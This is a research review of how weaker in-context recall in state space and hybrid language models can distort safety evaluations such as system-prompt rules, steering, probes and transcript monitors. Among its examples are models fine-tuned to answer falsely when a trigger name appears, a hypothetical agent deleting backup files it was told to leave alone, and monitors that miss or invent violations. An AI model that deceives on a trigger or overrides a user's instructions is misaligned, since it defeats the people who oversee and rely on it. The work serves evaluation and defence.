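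A model that answers two thirds of MMLU correctly must know a good deal about the subjects, so Bick and colleagues' conclusion that a model can do well on MMLU with little knowledge seems too strong. They based it on the pruned Llama's score on six knowledge benchmarks, which was only 39 per cent when guessing would give about 33. The missing layers may have helped the model put its knowledge into words, which it needs for scoring full texts but much less for choosing a letter. Either way, the experiment shows that a benchmark's score can depend heavily on one small component that has little to do with the subject of the questions.

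The drop from 66 to 25 per cent also depends on the pruning, which left the model with no other way to find the letter. The full Llama-3.1-8B has other ways. On a test of looking up one entry in a 20-pair dictionary, it scored 85.6 per cent intact, 76 without the same Gather Head and 62 without the same Aggregate Head. On MMLU, disabling ten retrieval heads lowered its score from 68.1 to 61.9, and disabling twenty lowered it to 38.1.

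The full Llamba-8B lost less than three points when the researchers disabled thirty heads, which they took as a sign that SSMs spread retrieval over many weak heads. The smaller Llamba-3B lost 11 points, so the pattern isn't uniform. The result also depends on whether they disabled the right heads, and the test they used to choose them was sensitive to small changes in the prompt. When they added a single space to the end of the dictionary prompt, they needed much longer dictionaries to see which heads mattered. Their published list of the 50 most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B doesn't include the two heads from the pruned model.

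### Putting attention back

Bick and colleagues swapped attention layers into an SSM to find out what it lacked. They first trained each layer of a Llamba-8B model separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then assembled the layers without further training. The assembled SSM scored 64 per cent on the knowledge tasks, against 69 for Llama, and 33 per cent on MMLU, against 67.

The researchers then replaced one SSM layer at a time with the original attention layer. Most swaps made little difference or lowered the MMLU score. Restoring layer 17, which contains two Aggregate Heads, raised the score from 33 to 50 per cent, closing half of the gap. Restoring only one of these heads raised it to 44 per cent, and restoring both raised it to 50.

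This is stronger evidence than the pruning, because putting back a small part restored the missing skill. But the layers had never been trained together. The finished Llamba-8B, whose layers were trained together, scored 60.7 per cent on MMLU, against 68.1 for Llama, and about the same as Llama on the knowledge tasks. Its 7.4-point gap on MMLU is much smaller than the 34-point gap, so the SSM layers could learn part of the missing skill.

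Hybrids seem to leave this lookup mostly to attention. In Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention, Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads (six, according to another passage in their paper) at the last position of the prompt, where the model picks its answer. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while the knowledge score stayed at about 70. The intact Mamba-2 layers couldn't make up for the loss. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) reports a similar result for RecurrentGemma and a later Jamba model. These hybrids retrieved nothing correctly without attention, but their retrieval was nearly perfect with 15 per cent of their attention heads.

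Results from newer models show that retrieval in hybrids depends on recurrent layers too, whereas Michalak and Abreu concluded that it depends only on attention. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested hybrids from the Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 families on retrieval from a dictionary of eight pairs. When they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after successive layers, retrieval stayed at chance until they kept one particular attention layer. But removing only the first recurrent layer reduced accuracy to 5 per cent or less in the models they studied, even with all the attention layers in place.

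Some recurrent layers help determine what the attention layer looks for. Zeng and colleagues used two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output of one block of recurrent layers from the first prompt into the second, at the last token only. Qwen3.5-9B then answered the first prompt's question in 99 of 100 cases. A safety method that edits recurrent layers could therefore damage a hybrid's recall without changing its attention layers, though Zeng and colleagues did not test this.

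### Arithmetic, reasoning and chat

Bick and colleagues also tested full models with retrieval heads disabled on GSM8K (school maths problems) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). With twenty heads disabled, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent on GSM8K and from 45.1 to 29.2 on BBH. Its knowledge score fell much less, from 68.5 to 64.8. Zamba2-7B fell from 60.5 to 27.6 per cent on GSM8K.

These drops show that transformers and hybrids use retrieval heads for maths and reasoning, but not that poor retrieval is why SSMs do worse. The Llamba models had not been trained on maths, so the researchers left them out of the GSM8K test. On BBH, Llamba-8B scored only 11 per cent and stayed at about that level when the researchers disabled its heads.

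A follow-up by Bick, Xing and Gu, *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), fills part of this gap. They converted a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into a pure SSM, and into hybrids that kept a few of its 512 attention heads. The pure SSM matched the original on knowledge tasks but scored 25.1 per cent on GSM8K, against the original's 33.1. Keeping the ten heads that mattered most for dictionary lookup raised GSM8K to 34.4 per cent and dictionary lookup from 13.2 to 99.0 per cent. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar pattern.

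MMLU improved less in that experiment. The pure SSM version of Llama scored 39.2 per cent, the hybrid with ten heads 42.1 and the original 46.0, so the ten heads closed less than half of the gap. Dictionary lookup doesn't measure everything a model needs to answer multiple-choice questions. All the models in the follow-up had fewer than 3 billion parameters, so a larger model may need more than ten heads.

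The format of a question can affect a model's score as much as its subject. Bick and colleagues tested models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, in its regular form and in a chat version where the model has to write its answer. Disabling twenty heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score from 54.9 to 47.3 per cent on the regular version and from 84.3 to 49.3 per cent on the chat version. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Since the questions were the same, the extra loss on the chat version probably comes from retrieval. Bick and colleagues expected the chat format to put SSMs at a disadvantage too, but they reported this comparison only for transformers.

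### Disagreement about the mechanism

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) came to a different view of how SSMs retrieve information. (This is not the Arora who led *Zoology*.) They trained small models from scratch on associative recall with 32 key-value pairs per prompt. To find where a model stored the link between a key and its value, they changed the key in the prompt, which made the model fail. They then restored the original activations at a single token and checked whether the right answer came back.

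In transformers, restoring the value token between the two layers recovered the answer. The first layer had therefore stored the key there for the next layer to find. In Mamba, restoring the value token did almost nothing, while restoring the token that asked the question usually recovered full performance. Most of these Mamba models did the whole lookup in one layer. This appeared to conflict with the two-stage mechanism that Bick and colleagues had found. They replied that small models trained on an artificial task may work differently from large language models.

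A closer look inside Mamba reduced the conflict. Its short convolution usually carried information about a key to the position of the next key, where the SSM part of the same layer could retrieve it. So Mamba also used two stages, both inside one layer. Arora, Rathi and colleagues then tried a task where keys and values could be several tokens apart. On this task, Mamba models without the convolution learned to store the link between key and value at the value's position and retrieve it in the next layer, much as transformers do. The researchers suggested that this might explain what Bick and colleagues saw in models trained on ordinary text.

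The way large SSMs find answers remains uncertain, because Bick and colleagues examined so few of these models. The Llamba models learned by imitating Llama layer by layer, so they may have inherited its way of finding answers. Falcon-Mamba-7B was the only pure SSM in their experiments that didn't learn from a transformer in this way.

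## How a recall gap enters the score of a safety method

Several safety methods work only if the model can find something in its context, such as an example, its own earlier answer or, in the simplest case, a rule written in the prompt. A model with poor recall will score badly on such a method even if everything else about the method works.

### Remembering a rule and obeying it

An assistant that follows the rule "never give out a customer's address" has to recall the rule when somebody asks for an address, and then obey it. If *r* is the probability that the model recalls the rule and *o* is the probability that it obeys a rule it has recalled, the probability of success is

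$$s = r \times o$$

Suppose a transformer recalls the rule in 98 per cent of cases and a recurrent model in 60 per cent, and both obey the rule in 90 per cent of the cases where they recall it. The transformer scores 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.88 and the recurrent model scores 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. The whole difference comes from recall, though someone who saw only these scores might think the recurrent model was less obedient. Perfect obedience would raise the recurrent model's score only to 0.60, while recall as good as the transformer's would raise it to 0.88.

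The formula assumes that a model always breaks a rule it has forgotten. Some models would keep an address private without any rule. If that happens with probability *b*, the score becomes

$$s = r\,o + (1 - r)\,b$$

With *b* at 0.30 for both models, the scores are 0.89 and 0.66, so the gap shrinks from 34 points to 23. A tester can measure *b* by leaving the rule out and estimate *r* by asking the model in a separate run what the prompt says about addresses. To estimate *o*, the tester can move the rule to just before the request, where even a model with poor recall should recall it. The new position may also make the model more likely to follow a rule it recalls, so this estimate could be too high.

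Models that recall instructions well can still fail to follow them. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) tested transformers on about 1,100 conversations covering nine tasks. One task required the model to repeat an earlier instruction, and another required it to keep something secret for the rest of the conversation. GPT-4o repeated instructions with an average score of 0.82 on a zero-to-one measure of word overlap, and 61 per cent of its answers scored 1.00. But its results on five of the nine tasks got worse as conversations grew longer, and GPT models were worse at keeping secrets than at repeating instructions. Han concluded that forgetting was not the main cause of these failures.

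*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of failure in a simplified model of a transformer layer, where the rule applies but other text in the prompt has more influence on the output. Language models in general also do worse in long conversations. *@skills* (2026), a paper on loading instructions only when a model needs them, cites an average loss of 39 per cent compared with the same tasks in a single turn. A recurrent model that follows its rules less reliably after fifty turns may therefore do no worse than a transformer.

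### Measurements on recurrent and hybrid models

With short prompts, hybrids seem to follow instructions about as well as transformers. Merrill and colleagues gave Olmo Hybrid and the comparable transformer, Olmo 3, nearly the same fine-tuning and tested both on IFEval and IFBench, two benchmarks of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. After the last stage of fine-tuning, the hybrid scored 80.5 on IFEval and the transformer 82.0. On IFBench, the hybrid scored 33.3 and the transformer 29.3. The differences after the earlier stages were 2.5 points or less. Merrill and colleagues did not examine how the change of architecture affects safety.

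Pure recurrent models can have much more trouble with long prompts. In the same paper, Falcon-Mamba-7B scored 68.2 on RULER at 4,000 tokens, 23.8 at 16,000 and zero at 64,000. At 16,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 84.1 and Olmo Hybrid 90.0. Falcon-Mamba might therefore be unable to recall a rule at the top of a 16,000-token prompt, though this is an inference, because RULER tests other kinds of recall.

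RULER could also exaggerate the problem for rules, because many of its tasks require the model to retrieve an item by its exact name, while a request for an address rarely repeats the wording of the rule. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured prediction loss on rare words that reappeared at least 512 tokens after their first mention. The recurrent designs' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than the transformer's when the same token came before both mentions, but only 0.02 to 0.20 nats higher when the preceding token was different. A recall check should therefore prompt the model for the rule in much the same way as the safety test does.

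One apparent advantage of a system prompt is that the rule comes before the text it applies to. As in the lookup tests described earlier, the model can then use the rule to select what to keep as it processes the text. When the rule comes after the text, the simplest remedy in *Just read twice* (2024) is to give the model the whole prompt twice.

Mamba-2 still made mistakes on the phone-book test when the prompt named the person first. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) looked for the cause in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models had to retain only one ten-digit number. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the accuracy of NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter model on long phone books.

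This happens because each Mamba layer has gates that set how strongly the current token changes the layer's state, and it computes them from that token's activations alone. The gates can respond to the name in the question only after the name has influenced the activations at the matching entry. Yarden and colleagues trained probes to tell the right entry from the others. Without the extra word, the probes needed activations from nearly ten layers into the network to do this well, and the gates took several more layers to reflect the difference. By then, some of the layers that matter for retrieval had already updated their states. With the extra word, the difference was clear within one or two layers.

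To test whether the gates caused the errors, the researchers copied the gate values for the ten digits from the run with the extra word into the run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with the extra word, and copying the values in the other direction lowered it. Making the gates for those digits much stronger brought accuracy close to 100 per cent.

The law firm from the earlier example could try the same trick. Its software could insert the word "confidential" beside each mention of a client's name in the correspondence, instead of relying on a list at the top of the prompt. Yarden and colleagues worked with phone numbers, so someone would have to test whether this also helps a model follow a confidentiality rule.

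### Where the two-step model breaks down

The formula assumes that recall must come before obedience. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) found that a hybrid model can follow some instructions without being able to look anything up. The researchers let a hybrid read a short context, deleted either its attention cache or its recurrent state, and then asked a question. In one task, the model had to look up a value in a small dictionary. In another, the context included an instruction to answer only in a certain language, and the question was in English. The table shows the share of correct answers for Qwen3.5-9B.

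| Memory of the context | Dictionary lookup | Requested language |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Attention cache only | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Recurrent state only | 0.00 | 0.62 |

With only its recurrent state, the model used the requested language 62 per cent of the time, even though it couldn't look up a single value and the two-step formula would therefore predict no obedience beyond the baseline *b*. With only the attention cache, the model could usually name the language in English when asked, but almost never used that language. Instructions to adopt a persona, such as a pirate or a detective, produced a similar but less extreme pattern in most of the models.

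Deleting half of a model's memory could disturb it in other ways, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In Qwen3.5-9B, the dictionary value always came from the first context and the language from the second. In Falcon-H1-34B, both came from the expected contexts in only about 72 per cent of cases.

The two-step model therefore fits rules that depend on a particular item, such as a client's name, better than rules about the general manner of answering. A recurrent model might fail to recall which clients are confidential and still answer cautiously. Afendulev and colleagues did not test refusals, so it is unclear whether an instruction to refuse harmful requests behaves more like a language rule or a dictionary entry. They also studied only hybrids, whereas a pure recurrent model has to hold both kinds of information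 in its state.

Eight of the nine intact hybrids followed the language rule well, using the requested language in 92 to 99 per cent of cases. The ninth, Jamba2-3B, did so in 63 per cent of cases and got only 59 per cent of the dictionary lookups right. A test of safety rules on Jamba2-3B would need to account for both weaknesses.

The same study found a software problem that can look like a complete failure to remember rules. Many public implementations of hybrid layers ignore a saved recurrent state when the next piece of text arrives as a block of several tokens, and they do so without giving an error message. In one model, the saved state had no effect on the output until the researchers fed in the text one token at a time. Depending on the software, an operator who processes a system prompt once and reuses the saved state for every customer might have this problem, and the model could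 then quote its instructions but not follow them.

### Other methods that depend on the context

The table lists the six safety methods that a recall gap is most likely to affect, with a check for each that doesn't involve safety. The false failures are predictions based on each method's steps. Researchers have measured the gaps in recall and copying directly, but mostly outside safety tests.

| Method | What the model has to find | What a false failure looks like | Check on the untreated model |
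|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment by examples in the prompt | The pattern that the examples share | It answers as if the examples weren't there | Teach it a harmless convention with the same number of examples |
| Rules in a system prompt | The rule that applies to the request | It follows the rule in short prompts but not in long ones | Put a harmless fact where the rule would be and ask for it |
| Training on a written policy | The relevant clause, and later its own reasoning | It cites the wrong clause or contradicts its own reasoning | Ask it to apply a harmless manual of the same length |
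| Self-critique against principles | Its own draft and the principle | It criticises things the draft doesn't contain | Ask for a harmless correction to a draft of the same length |
| Steering vectors from lettered answers | The option that belongs to each letter | The vector hardly changes the probability of either letter | Ask easy factual questions in the same format |
| Monitoring of long transcripts | Events that are far apart | It misses a violation or reports one that never happened | Plant two related harmless events and ask about them |

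**Steering vectors from lettered answers.** Paulo and colleagues used the answer letter both to compute their steering vectors and to measure the effect. Both steps require the model to link letters to options. SSMs are slow to learn this link, so a recall gap can affect both the vectors and their measured effect.

Suppose a model makes the link on a share *p* of the questions, and on the rest its activations at the letter contain nothing about the behaviour. If "A" and "B" show the behaviour equally often, the effect of the letters themselves averages out, and the steering vector is *p* times as long as it would be with perfect links. The vector can change the choice of letter only on the share *p* of questions where the model makes the link. If the effect is also proportional to the vector's length, the measured change is $p^2$ times its full size. As a rough estimate, a *p* of 0.7 would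 cut the measured effect by about half.

Because activations differ greatly in size between models, Paulo and colleagues did not rescale their vectors to a common length. A short vector would therefore have stayed short, although they tried a range of multipliers. Nobody knows *p* for their models. Asking both untreated models a few hundred easy questions, such as which of two words names a fruit, would provide an estimate.

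**Examples in the prompt.** Developers show the model several requests with good answers and hope that it continues in the same way. A recurrent model's success probably depends on what the examples teach. It might pick up a polite tone from a general impression of the prompt, but it would have to copy an exact refusal sentence word for word. The early Mamba model that labelled film reviews "Very Good" or "Funny" had trouble with this kind of exact format.

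More encouragingly, *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) reports that small Mamba models and transformers with ordinary attention learned about equally well when some examples in the prompt were misleading. But success at fitting functions doesn't guarantee that a model will copy a refusal, so a good check should use examples that resemble the safety examples in length and exactness.

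**Training on a written policy** teaches a model to recall the relevant part of the policy and reason from it before answering. To produce the training data, developers commonly put the policy in a model's prompt and have that model write out its reasoning. They then train on the requests and reasoning without the policy text, so the trained model should end up knowing the policy from its weights. SSMs store knowledge in their weights about as well as transformers do, so their weak recall from context matters mainly when they write the training data themselves or when their reasoning gets so long that they lose track of it.

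The reasoning itself could also be worse. After the last stage of fine-tuning, Olmo Hybrid scored 10.2 on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and Olmo 3 scored 20.4, although the two had been close after the first stage. Merrill and colleagues thought that training data better suited to the hybrid would help. They also found that the hybrid's scores dropped sharply without particular software settings. Nothing here suggests that recall caused the gap, but a safety method that relies on long reasoning could still do worse on the hybrid because of it.

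**Self-critique.** The model writes a draft, compares it with a principle such as "do not encourage illegal acts", and revises it. To revise, it has to find the offending sentence and copy the rest mostly unchanged. A model that copies badly might remove the wrong sentence or introduce new mistakes. If developers use self-critique only to produce training data, they can avoid the problem by having a transformer write the critiques.

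**Monitors of long transcripts.** A monitor is a model that reads the record of another model's work and flags harmful actions. For example, a user may say on page 2 that nobody should touch the backup files, and the other model may delete them on page 30. The deletion looks harmless to a monitor that has forgotten page 2.

Poor recall could also cause false alarms. Afendulev and colleagues gave hybrid models a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep" had been on the list. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered yes in 89 per cent of cases, against 1 per cent for unrelated words. The intact model never made this mistake. A pure recurrent monitor has no attention cache to correct the error, so it might report a violation that never happened because the transcript contains something similar.

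Researchers have started to use SSMs as safety classifiers. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a 130-million-parameter Mamba that learned to recognise toxic messages and then jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Judging one message at a time doesn't require the classifier to connect events thirty pages apart, so success at this task would not show that it can monitor long transcripts well.

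### When weakness looks like safety

A lack of skill can also make a model look safer than it is. To do harm, a model has to be willing to carry out a harmful request and able to do it. If *c* is the probability that the model can carry out the request and *f* is the probability that it refuses, an attack succeeds with probability

$$a = c\,(1 - f)$$

Suppose a transformer can carry out 95 per cent of the requests in a test and refuses 80 per cent of them. Its attack success rate is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A recurrent model that can carry out only 30 per cent and refuses 40 per cent has a rate of 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. The two look about equally safe, although the recurrent model refuses half as often. If a later version of it can carry out as many requests as the transformer and still refuses 40 per cent, its attack success rate will rise to 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

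A recall gap is most likely to affect a safety score when the attack depends on the context. Some attackers fill a prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests, and others hide pieces of a request in a long document. A model that can't learn from the examples or find the pieces will resist these attacks whether or not the safety method works. A tester can estimate *c* by giving the untreated model harmless requests with the same structure.

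Tests of secrecy have a similar weakness. Han counted a secret as safe if it did not appear in the model's replies, so a model that had forgotten the secret would pass. The Mistral models in the study were worse than others at retrieving and tracking information but relatively better at a group of tasks that included keeping secrets. Forgetting could explain this, though Han did not test whether it did. Poor recall can also lower a model's score, because a model that forgets only the instruction to keep quiet will probably reveal the secret.

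Unusable output creates a different problem, because the score depends on what the judge looks for. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) used a 130-million-parameter Mamba model without safety training. One automated judge searched its replies for refusals and another searched for signs of compliance. Both had a detection rate of 0.0, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the judges and the model. Depending on the judge, an evaluator might call the model unsafe because it never refused or safe because it never complied.

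Suppose a steered model responds to 100 harmful requests with 40 refusals, 20 harmful answers and 40 nonsensical replies. The attack success rate is 20 per cent if only harmful answers count as successes, and 60 per cent if everything except refusals does. The sensible solution is to report nonsense separately and check whether the untreated model produces it too.

Steering can cause nonsense if the vector is too strong, so Bosco and Srinivasan kept theirs below the strength at which the output became incoherent. They also had two people check their automated judge, whose few mistakes all made attacks look more successful than they were. Afendulev and colleagues warn that some hybrids also produce fluent-looking nonsense when they run on a newer version of a library than the one their code was written for.

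### Does the cause of a failure matter?

An operator might reasonably say that the cause of a failure doesn't matter. If the assistant gives out a customer's address, the customer suffers the same harm whether the model forgot the rule or ignored it, so the safety method has failed either way.

This is right when deciding whether to deploy a particular model with a particular method, as long as the test resembles how people will use the model. But some tests require skills that the method itself doesn't. For example, a test may require a steered chatbot to choose between "A" and "B", which nobody talking to it needs it to do. If a steering vector makes the chatbot more honest in conversation but has no effect on lettered answers, the operator should keep using it, because rejecting it over the test would leave the model without a safeguard that works.

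By contrast, a rule in a system prompt is useless to a model that can't retrieve it, so a recall gap is a good reason not to rely on the method, at least with prompts as long as those in the test. The operator could repeat the rule closer to the request, mark the relevant items in the text, or choose a hybrid with better recall. The operator could also use a method that needs only the current request. Bosco and Srinivasan trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99, even though the smallest model would probably do badly on any long-context test.

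A test may require a skill that the method needs in one setting but not in another. The law firm's test puts ten pages of correspondence between the list of clients and the question. If the firm's lawyers work with prompts of that length, the assistant needs to remember the list across ten pages. If they usually paste in a single short letter, most of the difficulty comes from the test, and a shorter test would better predict how the assistant will behave.

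For researchers, the cause also determines what to try next and how far the result applies. If only the test needs the missing skill, they should change the test before claiming that the method doesn't work on SSMs. If the method needs it, they should probably work on the model's recall instead of redesigning the method. When Lindqvist and Orvieto used their recall-focused changes throughout the training of a Kimi Delta Attention model instead of only in the last fifth, recall improved further without making general language modelling any worse. A finding that written rules fail on one recurrent model may therefore not apply to another model with the same architecture.

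Better recall won't necessarily fix the safety score. If the recurrent model in the first example had obeyed only 60 per cent of the rules it recalled, it would have scored 0.36, and raising its recall to 0.98 would have brought it only to 0.59. The researchers would then have found a second problem, which the poor recall had partly hidden.

Some methods depend on attention itself. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* increases the attention that a transformer gives to instruction tokens so that it follows the instructions more closely. A pure SSM has no attention weights to increase, so this method can't work on it in its original form, however good its recall is. Researchers would have to find an equivalent, perhaps by strengthening the gates that control what the model writes into its state.

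## What transfer tests on recurrent models have found

Most transformer methods that researchers have tried on recurrent models work to some degree. The cause of a low score is sometimes clear from the published numbers. A missing skill may explain some of the low scores, but the most dramatic failure came from a badly estimated steering direction. In several comparisons, the transformer did worse than the recurrent model.

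### Steering measured by answer letters

In the 2024 test by Paulo and colleagues, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba 2.8b and at most 0.20 in the transformer BTLM-3b. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for survival instinct and the second is for hallucination. Steering barely changed sycophancy in either model, so there is no reason to attribute the weak effect in Mamba to recurrence.

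Even slightly weak letter retrieval could explain part of the difference. By the squared estimate given earlier, Mamba would show 0.15 instead of 0.20 if it linked letters to options on about 87 per cent of questions, assuming that BTLM always made the link and the vectors worked equally well in both models. Paulo and colleagues did not test how well either untreated model picks the letter of an answer it knows, so this explanation is a guess.

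Ordinary variation between models could also produce a difference of this size. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six transformers with vectors built from lettered answers. The side effects on refusals varied widely across behaviours and models. A comparison of one transformer with one SSM can't separate the effect of architecture from this variation.

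Paulo and colleagues also compared two larger models, RWKV-v5 7b and Llama-2-7b-chat. Steering had smaller effects on RWKV than on Llama for some behaviours, including refusal, but its effects on RWKV were more consistent. Llama's response did not always grow with the strength of the steering vector. The two models had different training data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about architecture than the one between Mamba and BTLM.

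Steering RWKV's recurrent state gave a more encouraging result in a test without letters. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between the model's states after the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English". When they added half of that difference to the state just before the model replied to a request for a story about dogs, RWKV wrote the story in French.

This fits the later finding that hybrid models can keep a language instruction in their recurrent state. It also suggests that steering can have a large effect on a recurrent model when the test doesn't depend on letters. But the stories are selected examples, and the researchers had no equivalent for the transformers.

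On the lettered questions, steering the state worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Combining it with ordinary steering usually increased the effect slightly, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggested that ordinary steering already changes the state, because each layer computes its state from the activations.

### Predictions from the middle of a model

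The logit lens and the tuned lens show what a model would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. Researchers take the residual stream after any layer and apply the model's final step to it:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U, \qquad \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, LayerNorm rescales it, and $W_U$ converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The tuned lens adds a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, which researchers train so that each layer's prediction resembles the model's final one. The method does not involve attention, so there was good reason to expect it to transfer to recurrent models.

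Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4 model, and compared them with lenses for Pythia transformers. All of these models were trained on the Pile. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth.

The one difference was that the lenses had higher perplexity on Mamba than on the other models at the same relative depth. Mamba uses one table of vectors to read tokens in and write them out, while the other models use two separate tables. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens therefore tends to return the token the model has just read instead of predicting the next one.

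Paulo and colleagues suspected that this shared table caused the higher perplexity, but they did not train a Mamba model with separate tables to check. If they are right, recurrence is not the cause, and a transformer with a shared table should also have higher perplexity. Weak recall is an unlikely cause, because the test uses ordinary text, which Mamba predicts about as well as Pythia does.

### Probes on models that answer falsely

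The most informative part of the 2024 study is probably its test of probes on models trained to answer some prompts falsely. For each of eleven tasks, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Mamba and one of BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and falsely when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". A good probe therefore had to work on harder questions and identify the correct answer even when the model gave a false one.

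Logistic regression, one of the probing methods, searches for the weighting of the activations that best separates true from false examples. Its average AUROC was 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for BTLM. Difference in means, another of the methods, subtracts the average activation for false examples from the average for true ones. Its average AUROC was 0.78 for Mamba and 0.75 for BTLM.

The paper's appendix also gives each model's own score on the hard questions with "Alice", where it was supposed to answer correctly. The two models' scores were within 0.03 on ten of the eleven tasks and within 0.06 on the other. Neither model had a large advantage in the knowledge the probes were meant to find, so this is a much fairer comparison than the steering test. The table shows five of the tasks, with Mamba's AUROC first and BTLM's second.

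| Task | Model's own answers | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.91 / 0.67 |
| Subtraction | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Squaring | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.52 / 0.54 |
| Multiplication | 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.48 | 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Modular addition | 0.59 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.49 / 0.55 |

On modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, both models scored only 0.59 and the probes scored close to chance. The low probe scores are weak evidence against the method, because neither model could do the task well and there may have been little for a probe to find. They also don't indicate a problem specific to Mamba.

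Squaring is different because both models could do it reasonably well, scoring 0.77 and 0.76, yet the probes still did no better than chance. A simple lack of ability therefore can't explain the failure, at least when the prompt contained "Alice". Recurrence can't explain it either, because the probes failed just as badly on the transformer. The probes may not have generalised from easy squares to hard ones, or the researchers may have read the activations at an unsuitable layer. The fine-tuned models may also have stopped computing the correct square when the prompt contained "Bob", which would leave the probes with nothing to detect.

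Multiplication produced the largest difference between the architectures. The models' own scores were 0.63 and 0.60, but logistic regression reached 0.83 on Mamba and 0.48 on BTLM. A 0.03 gap in skill can't plausibly explain a 0.35 gap in probe scores. The transformer's activations did contain the information, because difference in means reached 0.85 on them, almost the same as on Mamba. The cause must be how logistic regression fitted those activations. If the results had been reversed, someone could easily have concluded that probes don't work on SSMs.

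These multiplication results also show that a probe can score higher than the model itself. The difference-in-means probes scored about 0.25 higher than both models' answers, so the activations contained more information about the right answer than the models used. The explanation for modular addition is therefore only probable, since the activations there might also have contained information that the models' answers didn't reflect.

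Multiplication alone accounts for nearly half of Mamba's average lead with logistic regression. Without it, Mamba would average 0.75 and the transformer 0.71. Mamba's advantage on science questions is harder to explain, because both models answered almost all of them correctly and the transformer's probes were worse with both methods. That gap shows how much probe scores can differ between two models with the same knowledge.

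Some of the eleven tasks were poor tests of whether a probe can recover the truth when a model answers falsely. On a task about capital cities, for example, the models' answers were about as accurate with "Bob" in the prompt as with "Alice". The fine-tuning had a much stronger effect on addition, subtraction and a task about authors, where the models' own scores with "Bob" fell to between 0.21 and 0.36. On these three tasks, difference in means averaged 0.74 for Mamba and 0.72 for BTLM, so it recovered the truth about equally well in both.

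The paper's summary table overstates the gap between Mamba and the transformer for logistic regression on contrast pairs, a variant that compares two versions of each example. The table gives averages of 0.76 for Mamba and 0.52 for the transformer, a gap of 24 points. The transformer's detailed results average 0.71, which reduces the gap to about 5 points. The 0.52 matches the transformer's score on squaring, so someone may have copied it from the wrong column.

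Paulo and colleagues also tried to detect hard "Bob" prompts as anomalies. They combined the probe outputs from all layers and flagged prompts whose outputs were far from those normal for easy "Alice" prompts. Mamba did slightly worse here, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.84 when the detector used logistic regression.

About three quarters of that difference comes from one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the detector scored 0.60 on Mamba and 1.00 on BTLM. Mamba did better than BTLM on the task itself. But the detector has to pick up the effect of the name "Bob" on the activations, which task accuracy doesn't measure, so two models can be equally good at the task and still differ in something a method needs.

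### A harm probe moved from a transformer to an SSM

More than two years later, Bosco and Srinivasan asked whether a probe trained on one architecture could work on another without retraining. They ran the same prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B and recorded the activations of both. They then looked for the rotation that brought the two sets of activations as close together as possible:

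$$R = \arg\min_{R^{\top}R = I} \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert_F$$

Here $X_s$ holds the activations of the source model and $X_t$ those of the target, both rescaled to comparable sizes. The condition $R^{\top}R = I$ means that *R* can rotate the space but can't stretch or bend it. A more flexible map could have constructed a harm direction in Falcon-Mamba even if the two models represented harm quite differently, which is much harder to do with a rotation.

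The moved probe and Falcon-Mamba's own probe both separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly in the easier tests. Perfect scores could hide a loss from moving the probe, so the researchers made the test harder. They used XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts have similar wording and fall into eight categories, such as privacy and figurative language. They left out one category at a time, fitted the rotation and both probes on the other seven, and tested on the one left out.

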